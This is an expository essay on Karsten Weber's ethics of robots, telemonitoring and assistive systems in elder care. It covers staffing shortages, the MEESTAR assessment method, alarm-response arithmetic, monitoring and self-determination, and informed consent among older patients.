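# Karsten Weber on robots and assistive technology in elder care

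## Staff shortages and what care technology is expected to do

Karsten Weber is a German philosopher who studies how technology changes individuals' lives and societies. Much of his work deals with robots, monitoring systems and other technical aids for older people. He studied philosophy, computer science and sociology in Karlsruhe and earned his doctorate in philosophy there. Before his academic career, he trained in commercial data processing and worked in software development for a decade. According to Steiner Verlag's profile *Karsten Weber*, he co-leads the Institute for Social Research and Technology Assessment at OTH Regensburg, a Bavarian university of applied sciences, and is one of three directors of the Regensburg Center of Health Sciences and Technology.

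Weber's chapter *MEESTAR* (2015) is named after a workshop method he co-developed for finding ethical problems in care. In it, he argues that neither blanket acceptance nor blanket rejection of assistive technology is adequate in an ageing society. His main reason is demographic change, so much of his argument depends on whether an ageing population really creates the need he describes and whether technology can meet it.

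### The systems and the hopes attached to them

In German, the technology is called "age-appropriate assistance systems" and abbreviated AAL, from the English "ambient assisted living". Weber's examples vary widely. They include computer games that help very old people stay mentally fit, and telemonitoring, which measures a person's vital signs or movements at home and sends the data or an alarm to a care service. He also includes care robots such as the robot seal Paro, as well as networked homes and household robots that would let people with physical or mental impairments keep living in their own homes. He traces the idea to the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who in 1991 imagined computers that vanish into the background of everyday life.

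Developers first wanted to help old people live independently at home for longer. Frommeld, Haug and colleagues, including Weber, point out in the working paper *Nutzung digitaler Assistenzsysteme in der Pflege* (2021) that many systems now on the market or in development serve care home staff instead.

His 2015 chapter lists six aims behind the interest in these systems. Technology should:

- keep down the costs of health and long-term care, since more chronically ill old people and fewer contributors could leave large gaps in funding
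- relieve the shortage of labour
- help carers with physically heavy work, or do it for them, so that the job does not turn them into care cases themselves
- keep services going in thinly populated regions
- let old people who need care lead a self-determined life at home for as long as possible and still take part in social life
- open new markets, and so raise prosperity or at least secure it.

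Weber reports these aims without endorsing them, and they are hard to reconcile, since a new market depends on someone spending more while another aim is to control costs. Arne Manzeschke, a theologian who worked with Weber on MEESTAR, illustrates the tension in his chapter of the same volume. He cites an estimate of about 87 billion euros for the theoretical sales potential in Germany, compared with a willingness to pay of between 1 and 5 billion.

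### The demographic argument

The hope that technology will relieve the labour shortage rests on four premises: the need for care is rising, the number of paid and family carers is falling, immigration will not close the gap, and technology can support carers or take over some of their tasks.

The rise in the need for care is the least controversial point. In *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme*, a brochure from a study for the federal research ministry, Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues (2013) describe a threefold ageing, in which old people grow in number, make up a larger share of the population and live longer. In 2020 Germany had just under three people aged 20 to 64 for every person over 65. Weber notes that today's old people are in far better health than earlier generations were, so the need for care may grow more slowly than the number of old people. But he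 also notes that a growing number are chronically ill.

*Digitalisierung in der häuslichen Pflege und Therapie* (Haug, Currle and colleagues, 2022), a slide talk Weber co-authored, collects official figures on the supply of carers. These put the number of people in need of care at 4.1 million. Relatives looked after 56 per cent of them at home, and home-care services another 24 per cent. Family care is under strain. Manzeschke and colleagues cite evidence that a growing share of people in need of care live alone with little or no support network. They add that family members move apart for work and training, and that the relatives who do provide care are mostly women, who put off their own plans to do it.

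In May 2022 the Federal Employment Agency saw clear shortages of paid carers in both elder care and general nursing. A shortage does not prove that the number of nurses is falling, because demand may be growing faster than supply. Haug and colleagues present falling staff numbers only for preventive and rehabilitation clinics in Bavaria. Their figures also vary widely by place. In 2019, home-care services looked after 39 of every 1,000 residents aged 65 or over in Bavaria as a whole, but 70 in the town of Weiden, which also had twice as many home-care staff per older resident. Most staff in German care services work part-time, so in principle existing staff could work some additional hours.

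Weber gives immigration half a sentence, saying that it will not be able to solve the problem. He gives no figure and cites no study, although four of the six aims on his list carry a reference. His remark that many other industrialised countries are ageing too could lend the claim some support, since those countries will presumably also be looking for nurses abroad. But technology would be hard to do without only if immigration could not narrow the gap by much. That is a stronger claim than saying immigration cannot close the gap entirely, and Weber's half-sentence does not establish it.

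Even a large and lasting staff shortage would not mean that machines can fill the gap, and Weber and his co-authors have cast more doubt on the assumption that they can than on any other.

### Does the technology save labour?

Manzeschke and colleagues examined projects that the ministry was funding in 2012 and concluded that many of the planned arrangements needed a great deal of staff time, which requires both money and available staff. An alarm, to use an example that Weber takes up in 2015, is of little use if a service has cut the number of carers who can respond. Manzeschke and colleagues add in their brochure that even if the demand for nurses stopped growing, new and possibly more expensive jobs could appear in maintenance. They therefore want an economy-wide calculation of costs, benefits and effects on the labour market. In 2013 nobody had yet shown that the systems were cost-efficient.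 The comparison was difficult because so much home care takes place in private networks, where its real cost is almost impossible to determine.

The brochure's example of "instant care" shows who might take on the extra work. A carer or care assistant goes to an older person at short notice whenever help is needed. Existing staff could probably not manage this, so providers were preparing to bring in informal helpers. Unplanned calls require a very large pool of volunteers with time to spare, who tend to have little or no paid work. In 2015, Weber specifies that they are retired, out of work against their will, or, in most cases, women looking after children. Like the people they would care for, these helpers may be in a vulnerable position, and unpaid work would not improve it. They would also be held to the standards of a profession that now trains some of its members at university, and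 would carry moral and legal responsibility for mistakes.

This warning rests on limited evidence. The ten-month study drew on project plans, interviews and focus groups, but did not measure working hours before and after a system was introduced.

Recorded costs could also fall without any reduction in the work of care. Manzeschke describes how this might happen under a reform of German care insurance that was being prepared when he wrote. The reform ties a person's care grade largely to independence in everyday activities, and the assessment rules define independence as managing without another person, even if aids are used. Someone who manages with a device would therefore receive a lower grade, and the insurance fund would pay less. Manzeschke suspects that this could become a strong, probably unintended incentive to prefer technical help to human help.

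Weber's institute later surveyed people who run care services as part of DAAS-KIN, a project on the spread of assistance systems and the obstacles to their use. In the summer of 2019, just under 100 managers and heads of nursing from ten German states answered an online questionnaire, 47 per cent from home care and 53 per cent from residential care. The published charts are based on 75 answers.

Nearly all the residential homes (97.5 per cent) used at least one digital system, compared with 45.7 per cent of the home-care services. The homes mostly used these systems for record-keeping; 85 per cent had a digital documentation system, and 70 per cent had safety systems such as fall sensors. About three homes (7.5 per cent) had care robots, which in this survey meant equipment for hands-on care such as lifting aids. No one had a service robot for fetching and carrying.

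Few of the managers expected machines to replace people. For care robots, 88.5 per cent thought they would replace human labour little or not at all, and 3.8 per cent thought the opposite. The highest share expecting replacement was 18.9 per cent, for safety systems. Staff cuts also had little influence on the managers' decisions, with 27 per cent seeing them as an argument against digital systems and 6 per cent as an argument in favour. Frommeld and colleagues conclude that managers rarely expect job losses and do not regard the technology as a general solution to the shortage of skilled staff.

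The managers were more hopeful about relief for the staff who remain. About 59 per cent named easier work as an advantage and 58 per cent named less physical strain, while 35 per cent feared a more complicated working day. Half of those who answered the question thought care robots would reduce the workload, and a quarter thought they would increase it. The robot figures deserve little weight because they are guesses about machines that most of the managers had never worked with. The question asked about systems already in use, yet the chart also shows answers for service robots, which none of the respondents had.

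Between October 2019 and January 2020, researchers from the same project interviewed eight people from care services and four from research and business, all of whom had first-hand experience of such systems. The interviewees reported less physical and mental strain, fewer errors and time savings, above all in administration, and said that carers could spend the saved time with patients. These reports count against the gloomier reading of the 2013 brochure, but they also suggest that the systems mainly reduce paperwork, which helps a short-staffed ward but still leaves staff to do the washing and lifting. Interviews with twelve people chosen for their experience cannot establish how large the effect is.

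How common care robots are depends partly on what one counts. Frommeld and colleagues reviewed the literature in June 2020 and found six studies with original data, covering 1,731 people who worked in care. In one study, 39 per cent reported robotic lifting aids, but only 1 per cent reported robots like Paro. Another put Paro-type robots at 5 per cent and tablets for entertainment and activity at 47 per cent. A third found 21 per cent for robots in general. So robots for company were still rare by then, unlike lifting equipment. These figures are more than six years old and don't show how far robots have spread since. The managers' plans did not suggest a rapid change. They thought investment in care robots was likely at 22.6 per cent of the residential homes, compared with 85.3 per cent for documentation. More than half of the respondents expected carers and residents to reject care robots.

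### Funding what people need

Weber's later publications combine concern about the staff shortage with doubts about care technology. In the 2021 working paper, he and his co-authors call the lack of care staff acute and pressing, and say that the pandemic had made this plain. They also describe the results of public funding as rather modest, although the research ministry had supported the field on a large scale since 2008. In *Gute Technik für ein gutes Leben im Alter?*, a book from the same year, Weber and his co-editors, among them Frommeld and Scorna, write that it is largely unknown how widely and how quickly the systems are spreading. He also co-edited *Digitale Technik für ambulante Pflege und Therapie II* (2023), a conference volume on Bavarian projects that had received more than 12.5 million euros, including his own institute's trial of telepresence robots for stroke patients. He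 wrote no chapter for it, so its contributors' hopes for digital home care are not evidence of his own view.

Weber had already offered an explanation for the poor return in the 2015 chapter. He argues that public money follows a "technology push", supporting what industry and laboratories can build. He wants a "demand pull", in which funding starts from what people need. Otherwise, firms collect subsidies for work they would have done anyway, money goes to products that nobody was waiting for, and the subsidies distort the market. In the longer term, a society that builds its care around one kind of system may find that it cannot afford to switch to another.

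Others had reached a similar conclusion. A study of barriers to use, cited in the 2013 brochure, found that developers had hardly adapted their products to older users and that technology was driving development. About eight years later, the people interviewed for DAAS-KIN still said that the systems on sale did not fit into daily care and that developers paid too little attention to actual need.

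"Demand" is ambiguous here. If it means what customers will pay for, the roughly one billion euros at the lower end of Manzeschke's range would justify rather little, and the poorest would count least. According to the brochure, users also tend to take an interest only once they urgently need help, which makes their wishes hard to know in advance. Weber's remedy is to involve everyone concerned in the design, from the people receiving care to the services that provide it, before a finished product reaches the market.

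Weber argues for the change on grounds of justice, within a generation and between generations. He holds that scarce resources should go to those who need them most, the old and very old people of today and tomorrow, rather than to companies with profits in the billions that take public money to develop products that have no business model and, in many cases, meet no real need.

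## Why Weber judges the care arrangement and not the device

Weber wants funding to start from people's needs, which depend on much more than equipment. In their 2013 brochure, Manzeschke and colleagues, including Weber, therefore assess the "socio-technical arrangement", or care arrangement, and argue against judging assistance systems as purely technical objects. In such an arrangement, a particular person in particular social surroundings needs particular help, and some combination of people and technology provides it.

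A fall sensor has the same hardware and software wherever it is installed, but the care arrangement around it can differ greatly, even between neighbours. The arrangement includes the sensor, the woman who might fall, the stairs in her house, the son who lives two hours away, the service that receives the alarm, the number of carers on duty that night and whoever pays for the call-out.

### Why a verdict on the device settles little

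In the brochure, the authors take the wider view because these systems are meant to help both older people and those who care for them. A system can relieve one group and burden the other. The authors do not think anyone can decide in advance whose relief should come first, so they ask the people involved to weigh this openly and reach an agreement.

The same device can also have different effects depending on rules unrelated to its hardware. In his 2015 chapter, Weber considers several ways to pay for the extra work when someone sets off an emergency alarm. If social insurance pays, some people might fake emergencies for company, a possibility that focus groups found plausible. If users pay for each call, sick people who often have good reason to call will pay more through no fault of their own, while others may avoid calling to save money and put their health at risk. A subscription raises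 the question of what happens when someone has used up their calls and has another emergency.

Arrangements also change over time. Manzeschke and colleagues use the term "tipping point" for the moment when such a change turns help into a burden. They take the image from picture puzzles in which a viewer can see either of two pictures but never both at once. For example, a system that takes over everyday tasks may be a relief at first, but its user may gradually lose the abilities needed to live alone. An offer to take part in social life can become an expectation, which is a burden for someone who would rather withdraw. A burden can also become a relief.

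A judgment about a care arrangement therefore holds only for a limited time, and the authors want people to repeat the assessment as health, family circumstances, technology and policy change. They identified possible tipping points in their study but did not document any cases in which a system reached one.

### An alarm with too few carers to answer it

Weber's main example is a rural home-care service. To keep costs down, the service employs fewer carers, so each looks after more people, and it installs telemonitoring with an emergency function to compensate. When the system reports a problem or a client presses the button, somebody has to respond. With fewer carers, either the person in trouble waits longer or the other clients wait until the emergency is over. The system is meant to make clients safer, but the service could achieve that only by hiring more staff. Weber rules that out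 because of high costs and a shortage of carers, which are also the usual reasons given for installing such systems.

In an invented example, an alarm device works perfectly however many clients a lone carer has. Each alarm takes up 45 minutes of her time, including the drive, and her clients set off two in an eight-hour shift. Alarms then occupy 90 of her 480 minutes, or 19 per cent. If she has twice as many clients and they call at the same rate, four alarms take up 38 per cent of the shift. She now has five hours for planned visits instead of six and a half, and has to divide them among twice as many people, so each client's share falls by about 62 per cent. If alarms come at random and she answers them in turn, the average delay before she can set out rises from about 5 minutes to more than 13, even if she breaks off planned visits at once.

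Participants in the study's focus groups found Weber's scenario plausible, but that does not show how often services behave this way. The example also depends on what the alarm is compared with. In Weber's version the staff cuts come first, and a client who falls at night is probably still better off with a slow response than with no alarm at all. The example therefore shows that an alarm may fail to make up for the missing carers while clients feel safer than they are, but it does not show that the alarm makes anyone less safe. The case against the system would be stronger if the service had cut staff only because the alarm was available.

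### What MEESTAR can and cannot do

MEESTAR applies this way of judging in a workshop. People with different interests in a system, such as older people, relatives, carers, providers and developers, discuss a specific scenario under seven ethical dimensions: care, self-determination, safety, justice, privacy, participation and self-conception (how people see themselves). They consider each dimension for individuals, organisations and society, and each time choose one of four stages. At stage I, the use is harmless. At stage II, it is ethically sensitive, but people can deal with the problems in practice. At stage III, it needs constant attention or should not begin at all. At stage IV, it is unacceptable. In the focus groups held by Manzeschke and colleagues, stage I alone was never enough. None of the stages is positive, because they designed the model to guard against harm and did not want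 benefits to cancel out problems.

Weber states that MEESTAR cannot be used to reach a final verdict on assistance systems in general, or even on one system in all its possible uses, because the arrangements differ too much. It also cannot be used to ban a use outright. If people understand a system and its consequences and agree to it, he sees little or no ethical ground for objecting, though he considers it a serious problem when people cannot give informed consent. This is consistent with stage IV, which applies only to the case under discussion. A workshop could reject a tracking device for one care home resident without condemning tracking devices everywhere.

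MEESTAR is harder to reconcile with Weber's wish that people compare technical with non-technical solutions, and elaborate systems with simple ones, while openly stating the drawbacks of each. According to the brochure, participants assess the case at hand without comparing it with a hypothetical alternative. Participants in a workshop on the rural alarm could identify the slow response as a serious problem, but not determine whether the alarm was better than no alarm, or than one more carer on the night shift. To answer that, they would have to assess several arrangements and then weigh the results, including the benefits, by some other method.

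In 2016 Weber published an expanded version of the method, MEESTAR², and stressed that its dimensions can differ in importance and even conflict. His *Publikationsliste* also includes a 2017 article, "Demografie, Technik, Ethik", on methods for the normative design of care that uses technology, and a 2024 chapter with Debora Frommeld on a MEESTAR survey about telepresence robots. In a 2020 commentary, he and three co-authors applied the wider perspective to machine learning in healthcare, describing such applications as "part of an ecosystem" rather than stand-alone systems.

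### A test with a shower robot

Outside Weber's group, *A robotic shower system* (Klein and Schlömer, 2017) tried MEESTAR on a care robot. The European project I-SUPPORT was developing a shower with a motorised chair and a soft robotic arm for people who cannot wash themselves. Users could control it by voice, gesture or remote control. The researchers held four focus groups with 14 older people and nine professional carers. The participants saw drawings and a non-working model, so they had to imagine the arrangement they were judging.

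In the first three groups, participants placed stickers on the three dimensions that they considered most important for the robot.

| Dimension | Older people | Carers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Safety | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Self-conception | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Justice | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Care | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Participation | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Older people and carers agreed that self-determination was important but differed sharply on self-conception and justice, which fits the brochure's claim that judgements depend on who is making them. With only 20 people in these groups, the exact numbers are not very informative and can be misleading. For example, the older participants gave safety only three stickers but treated it as indispensable in discussion. The three care home residents in the fourth group then rated the robot at stage II on every dimension.

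The discussions were more informative than the stickers. The carers explained that during a shower they also talk with the person, who may see nobody else that day, encourage them to do what they still can, such as washing their own face, and check their skin for early signs of pressure sores. A test of the robot alone could show that it washed people safely and miss all of this. Some older people preferred the machine because it would give them privacy and let them choose when to shower, while others wanted a person's help. This supports Weber's view that the same system can suit one person and not another.

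Klein and Schlömer also found practical shortcomings. The seven dimensions are not everyday terms, and although the researchers had explained them simply, the definitions seemed to become less clear as the discussion went on. The three-hour sessions tired some participants, especially those living in a care home. After the first three groups, the team attended a workshop with one of MEESTAR's developers, then decided to focus on the individual level in the fourth. They left the organisational and societal levels for later groups with a more advanced prototype, so the study hardly tests the part of MEESTAR that goes beyond asking users what they think.

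Klein and Schlömer also raise a more basic doubt. They cite a review of the ethics literature on care robots in which Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues criticise approaches that assess robots by general principles instead of reflecting openly on their use. Klein and Schlömer think MEESTAR could be one of these approaches, which would be awkward for a method meant to look beyond the device. Weber refuses to assign MEESTAR to any ethical theory and recommends it as a way of structuring discussion. In this study it did start a discussion about what good care involves. But the team's next step was to develop a standardised assessment tool, which would save time and could easily narrow that discussion again.

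### Design faults and effects on society

The shower study also gives a reason to take the device itself seriously. The participants wanted an emergency stop, and no staffing plan can make up for a robotic arm that nobody can stop, an alarm that often fails, or a sensor that sends unprotected health data. Loss of abilities, one of the brochure's tipping points, may also be partly a matter of design, since a system that does everything for its users makes that loss more likely in many homes.

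The brochure's 15 guidelines include general rules for devices: users should be able to switch them off, faults must not endanger anyone's health, and operation should be simple and intuitive. Manzeschke later wrote that the guidelines were mainly for those who develop and sell the technology, whereas Weber emphasises in his 2015 chapter that they are also for users, relatives and care services. Rules for devices are compatible with judging care arrangements. A design can be bad enough to justify rejecting a system everywhere, but even a well-designed system may not help a particular person. Weber does not put it this way, but he holds that some ethical judgements follow from basic considerations and do not require experience with the system in use.

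Case-by-case judgement can also miss harms that arise only from many cases together. If thousands of families each have good reasons for installing an alarm, and every workshop puts it at stage II, services may start to plan for fewer night staff, and people who never wanted an alarm may lose the visits they relied on. MEESTAR partly addresses this by requiring participants to consider such effects at its societal level, but a group discussing one woman's flat does not know how many other groups are reaching the same conclusion. Somebody would have to add up the cases, using staffing and spending figures for a whole region. The brochure does call for an economy-wide calculation, but separately from MEESTAR.

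### Judging early enough

Timing is also a problem. David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it but can hardly foresee its effects, and by the time they can see the effects, it is established and hard to change. Judging arrangements seems to make this worse, since nobody can observe an arrangement before the system is in place. By then a care service may have signed contracts, trained its staff and planned its shifts around the system.

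Weber also answers the related objection that it was too early to assess systems that had barely reached the market. He replies that some judgements need no experience, and that analogies with other technologies can partly replace experience with the new one. He adds that technology has effects even before anyone uses it, because advertising creates expectations. Project websites and trade fairs almost always showed energetic old people, and this image can become an imposition on frail people. Early assessment also fits his call to involve everyone concerned in the design.

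This is a good answer for problems that many arrangements share. For example, people can work out that fewer carers will take longer to respond to an alarm without installing the system. The shower study suggests that people can also find problems in a drawing, although it could not show whether these were the ones that would matter in use. But Weber refuses to give final verdicts because arrangements differ so much, and the more they differ, the less an analogy or a drawing can reveal about any one of them.

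The brochure's guidelines reduce the risk by letting users back out. Users should be able to test a system thoroughly before they commit to it, and to end the contract if they feel watched or uneasy. Modular systems would give them more flexibility. These rules may protect a household, but they do little to help a district whose care service has already ended its night shift.

In *Technology or practices of care first?*, Krings and Weinberger (2025) propose continuing the assessment during everyday use. They work on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and call their approach "care-sensitive". They take the idea of "tinkering" from the philosopher Annemarie Mol and her colleagues. Tinkering means that people keep adapting the tools and the situation to each other.

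Krings and Weinberger's examples, from research projects in care settings, support Weber's view of devices. Some care home residents forgot their walkers or left them behind because there was no room for them at the dining table, and held on to handrails, carts and chairs instead. Nearly everyone with dementia who received a tracking device eventually forgot how to use it or that it existed. A humanoid robot had trouble at a threshold and in front of a pillar. These examples show how a device can fail in a particular place, but Krings and Weinberger give no figures on how common such failures are.

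Like Weber, Krings and Weinberger want repeated assessment and the involvement of those who give and receive care. The main difference is that in MEESTAR a group meets to judge a scenario, whereas in tinkering people change the system as they work with it. A carer who can adjust an alarm on the day it becomes a nuisance may catch a tipping point long before the next workshop. But tinkering takes time, and carers and volunteers in the projects already expected to need considerably more time and resources for charging batteries, installing updates and dealing with faults. In Weber's rural service, where the carers can barely keep up with the alarms, hardly anyone would be free to tinker. Krings and Weinberger also concede that local solutions are limited and do not transfer, so what one care home learns may be of little use to the next.

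## Paternalism, dependency and consent

Weber relies on informed consent, the usual safeguard against paternalism (overriding or steering a person's choices for their own good). But a system can also restrict people without anyone steering them, if they begin to live by its measurements or lose abilities because it does things for them. Consent lets people refuse a system that a carer wants to impose, but these harms develop after they have agreed to use it.

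A robot can steer people gently. KOMPAÏ, which Li describes in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era* (2022), supports people while they walk, records their vital signs and may advise them to stay indoors. Someone who can no longer judge the risks may be glad to leave that decision to the robot, and Li counts such delegation as a form of autonomy. But the robot assesses its surroundings less flexibly than a carer would, so it may keep someone indoors for no good reason. In a four-country study that Li cites, Draper and Sorell found that older people and carers mostly put autonomy first, giving safety equal weight only where serious harm was possible.

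### The telephone call after the boxing match

Weber's example of adapting to a system comes from the Daily Care Journal project, which defines a daily routine for each client and links it to normal ranges for vital signs. If a reading leaves its range, a carer can step in or at least ask whether everything is all right. Weber imagines a client who, against his habits, stays up in the middle of the night to watch a boxing match live. He drinks a little and gets excited, his readings leave the normal range, and the telephone rings. A surprise visit from the grandchildren or a very spicy meal could have the same result.

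The man now has to account for his evening, including the drink, even though nobody has forbidden him anything and the caller may be friendly. He can avoid the next call by going to bed on time. Weber fears that people in this position will change their behaviour to fit the norm. Their self-determination would suffer, and outside pressure would change how they see themselves. But safety and care are reasons to call, because the same readings could mean that the man is ill, and the service cannot find out without asking. Data protection does not resolve this conflict, since the service is using the right data for the agreed purpose.

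Manzeschke and colleagues want services to set thresholds with each person's habits and health in mind. Even when a reading is abnormal, they think the person's condition and wish for support should decide what happens. This would prevent some calls, but the service cannot know what the man wants on a particular night unless he tells it about the boxing match in advance, which would again mean reporting to it.

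Weber's case is invented, so it does not show how often people adapt in this way. The nearest recent evidence is Huang's *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care* (2026). In an experiment with 233 older people, Huang described care in which algorithms played either a small or a large part. With the more intensive version, participants felt more strongly that the system was deciding for them and watching them, and they felt less autonomous. In a survey of 298 people in communities with such services, those who thought the algorithmic care was more intensive also felt more watched (a coefficient of 0.44), felt more strongly that the system was deciding for them (0.40), and felt less autonomous (−0.36).

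These results support Weber's view that people can lose a sense of control even when nothing is forbidden. But Huang measured feelings, not behaviour, and the experiment used descriptions of care, so neither part of the study shows that anyone went to bed earlier.

Monitoring can also make people bolder. Huskic Beslic, Gillsjö and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities*, interviewed 17 Swedish care home residents aged 67 to 98. Residents felt safer because staff would come quickly after a fall, though the monitoring could feel intrusive and some wanted more control over it. One resident sometimes risked going to the bathroom without a walker, knowing that the staff would come. Care staff and managers helped to select the participants, which may have favoured contented residents. Still, the example suggests that an alarm that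 reacts only to a fall leaves people free to live as they like until they fall, while one that reacts to an unusual evening does not.

### Who answers for a missed fall?

The boxing fan could turn the monitoring off for the night. Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, whose legal study Weber quotes, holds that users must be able to do this at any time. In a Belgian focus group study that Li cites, older people insisted on being able to do the same with robots that infringe on their autonomy.

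But if the man falls while the system is off, the service will not know, and somebody will ask who is to blame. Weber calls this both a question of liability and an ethical problem, and suspects it will not always have a clear answer. Manzeschke and colleagues want the parties to settle responsibility in advance and explain the rules in plain language.

That is sensible, but any rule will affect whether people dare to use the switch. If the service remains liable, it has a reason to discourage them, or to avoid clients who often turn the system off. If users carry the whole risk, worried relatives may press them to leave it on. A pause that ends automatically in the morning would limit the danger. The service would also need to know that monitoring has stopped, or it could take the lack of alerts to mean that all is well. But then it could ring to ask why, and the man would have to explain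 himself again, unless the contract ruled out such calls.

Users may not need to choose between full monitoring and none. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends simple ways to pause a system or narrow what it records. The boxing fan could keep the fall alarm and turn off only the measurements that excitement affects. He would give up some protection against heart trouble, but the alarm would still cover the most obvious risk, a fall.

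### Passivity and lost abilities

Weber also defends people who do not want to be active. He values technology that helps people with impairments take part in social life, such as accessible homes and websites, but he objects when taking part becomes a duty. Plans to bring older people back into paid work or volunteering may use them for society's purposes and ignore the physical and mental decline that comes with age. He therefore argues for a right not to take part, to withdraw and to be passive, and says nobody should design a system that its users cannot escape.

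He regards this as a social rather than a technical problem. An off-switch does little for a woman whose daughter, doctor and care service all expect to see her daily exercise results.

The right to be passive is harder to apply when passivity makes people lose their abilities, which is one of the brochure's tipping points. Manzeschke and colleagues add that people who rely on a system for safety may stop looking after certain things themselves, but they did not measure anyone's abilities over time. The risk of such a loss must depend partly on what the device replaces. My Spoon, a feeding robot that Li describes, lets people who cannot use their arms or hands choose their food with a joystick. They have already lost the ability to feed themselves, so the robot can hardly cause that loss. The risk would be greater with a machine that dresses someone who can still manage the buttons.

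Li uses the bioethicist Bart Collopy's distinction between immediate autonomy, the freedom to choose now, and long-range autonomy, the freedom to choose over a longer period. Help with dressing may increase immediate autonomy but reduce long-range autonomy. A carer who withheld this help so that the person kept practising could protect their later freedom, but doing so against the person's will would be paternalism.

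Weber's idea of a right to be passive suggests that the choice belongs to the person, even if others consider it unwise. But someone who has lost an ability may no longer be able to do without the system, which makes the right to withdraw from it much less useful. People therefore need to hear about this risk before they agree, and to have a real chance to keep practising their abilities if they want to.

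A person can need help without losing self-determination. The scoping review *Ethics at the Intersection of Intelligent Assistive Technology, Ageing, and the Home* (2025) distinguishes between not needing outside support and being free to make informed choices. A woman who needs help with washing but decides when and how she gets it may have more say over her day than a man who manages without carers because sensors organise his.

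### Weber's argument from consent

Weber's argument has four premises:

1. At least in Western cultures, a person's autonomy is the decisive standard.
2. If people who need care know the conditions and consequences of using a system and then agree, there is little or nothing to be said against it.
3. Many of the intended users, such as people with dementia, cannot give informed consent.
4. A trustee can decide for them, but may not represent their interests.

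He concludes that there are no really good solutions for people who cannot consent, and that more technology will not provide one.

Being informed is demanding even for people who can consent. Manzeschke and colleagues point out that systems that work unnoticed can conflict with informed consent. Understanding the technology may not remove the burden. In Huang's survey, people with better digital skills were less likely to feel that intensive algorithmic care was taking decisions away from them. The effect on feeling watched was smaller and could have been due to chance.

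Manzeschke and colleagues recommend recording the wishes of people with dementia early, while they can still decide. They recommend using a system later only after a separate review and in line with the person's presumed will. At the early stage, people often have no medical need that would oblige an insurer to pay, so those who agree to a system and start getting used to it may have to pay for it themselves. They also cannot know how they will feel about it once the illness has advanced.

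More troublingly, the brochure suggests that developers could prevent people with dementia from interfering with a system because they may operate it wrongly. It softens this by proposing graded systems that match each person's remaining self-determination, with regular checks. But someone who can no longer explain an objection may still be able to refuse monitoring by pulling off a wristband, which they can't do with a sensor in the ceiling. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026), another scoping review, likewise finds a greater risk of monitoring without consent when sensors are built into the surroundings.

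The Schleswig-Holstein authority says that trustees must not pursue interests of their own, for example as operators of the system. In practice this excludes many obvious candidates. People interviewed for *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025) accepted decisions by the family or the healthcare team if someone explained the technology to the older person. But a care home team may want sensors because it is short of staff.

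Relatives also have interests, including their own peace of mind. But in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* (2025), a study of only children who live far from their parents, many participants put their parents' wishes above other considerations. One compared close monitoring to "being in a boarding school". Others saw little need to restrict even sensitive images within the immediate family.

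### Consent on a hospital ward

Weber has seen in his own research how difficult consent can be. In a chapter of Haltaufderheide, Hovemann and Vollmann's collection *Aging between Participation and Simulation* (2020), he and Amelie Altenbuchner describe a study of hip fracture patients. The patients, who were 86 years old on average, wore a motion tracker on the wrist for up to a year. The tracker counted their steps but could not locate them. A researcher visited each month to read the data and show them how far they had walked. The study involved no treatment, and patients could leave at any time.

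An ethics committee had approved the study, and the team gave patients a large-print explanation and let them try the tracker. Obtaining consent usually took up to a week. Many patients wanted to talk to relatives first, and some expected relatives to decide for them, although they had no legal guardian. After three days, some still took the researchers for nurses. Some were sure they had agreed to a different study. Others wanted to take part without knowing the details. Altenbuchner and Weber conclude that informed consent is an ideal that people do not always fully achieve.

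Relatives were not always reliable representatives. One patient asked for detailed information but never received it, because a relative refused to accept it. Another relative did not care whether the patient took part and left the decision to the researchers, who excluded the patient. Someone close to a third patient ended the patient's participation, saying the patient kept forgetting the tracker, although the tracker had recorded regular use.

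The researchers also made a protective decision themselves. A relative told them that a patient had delusions but still wanted the patient to join. They did not invite the patient, because home visits by strangers could be terrifying. This was probably kind, but a psychiatric illness does not by itself make someone incapable of deciding, and nobody asked the patient. The researchers defend such limits on autonomy where a situation could overwhelm someone. So in practice Weber accepts some paternalism, at least towards people whose capacity is in doubt.

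At the end of the chapter, the authors suggest that the debate on nudging might help make more patients willing to take part in research. Nudging means arranging a choice so that people are more likely to pick a particular option, without forbidding the others. The authors insist that participation must remain voluntary, but the suggestion fits poorly with Weber's idea of a right not to take part. The team recorded why 28 people refused. Half were not interested, and one did not want to "be controlled".

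This was a fairly easy case for informed consent, because the patients risked little and did not need the tracker to receive care. If misunderstandings were common even here, a signature on a home monitoring contract is weak evidence that the signer understood it.

### When the alternative is a nursing home

Older people often have much more to lose by refusing. *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* (2026) cites a US survey in which 77 per cent of older adults said they would prefer to stay in their own homes. If a woman's family tells her that she can do so only with sensors in every room, she may understand the system fully and agree to it because she dreads the nursing home. Weber's second premise stresses information, but informed consent must also be voluntary.

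The Swedish residents had already moved when they faced this choice. Huskic Beslic and colleagues report that the homes asked people to sign a consent form on moving in. Residents could choose functions such as a fall alarm or camera observation, and whether staff saw a blurred or a clear image. But all the roughly 30 residents in each home used the system, and those interviewed could no longer live in their previous homes because of their health. Residents had some choice about how staff monitored them, but perhaps little about whether to have the system.

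Weber could reply that a poor alternative does not make consent worthless. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die has still consented. Disregarding the woman's agreement to the sensors because her options were bad would take away the option she preferred, and would also be paternalistic. Manzeschke and colleagues similarly argue that someone who stays at home under monitoring gives up some privacy and self-determination but may still have more control over daily life than in a nursing home. Some people would choose a device even if a carer were available. Weber mentions situations that people find shameful, where technology can spare them the presence of others.

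This reply successfully defends the woman's right to decide, but it does not rule out serious objections to the arrangement. Her consent permits the service to monitor her without settling whether she should have had a better choice. It matters why her options are poor. If her illness has made living alone dangerous, the service is offering her a way to cope with a problem it did not cause. If the service cancelled the evening visits she relied on and then offered sensors instead, it created the pressure under which she agrees, and her consent does not excuse cancelling the visits.

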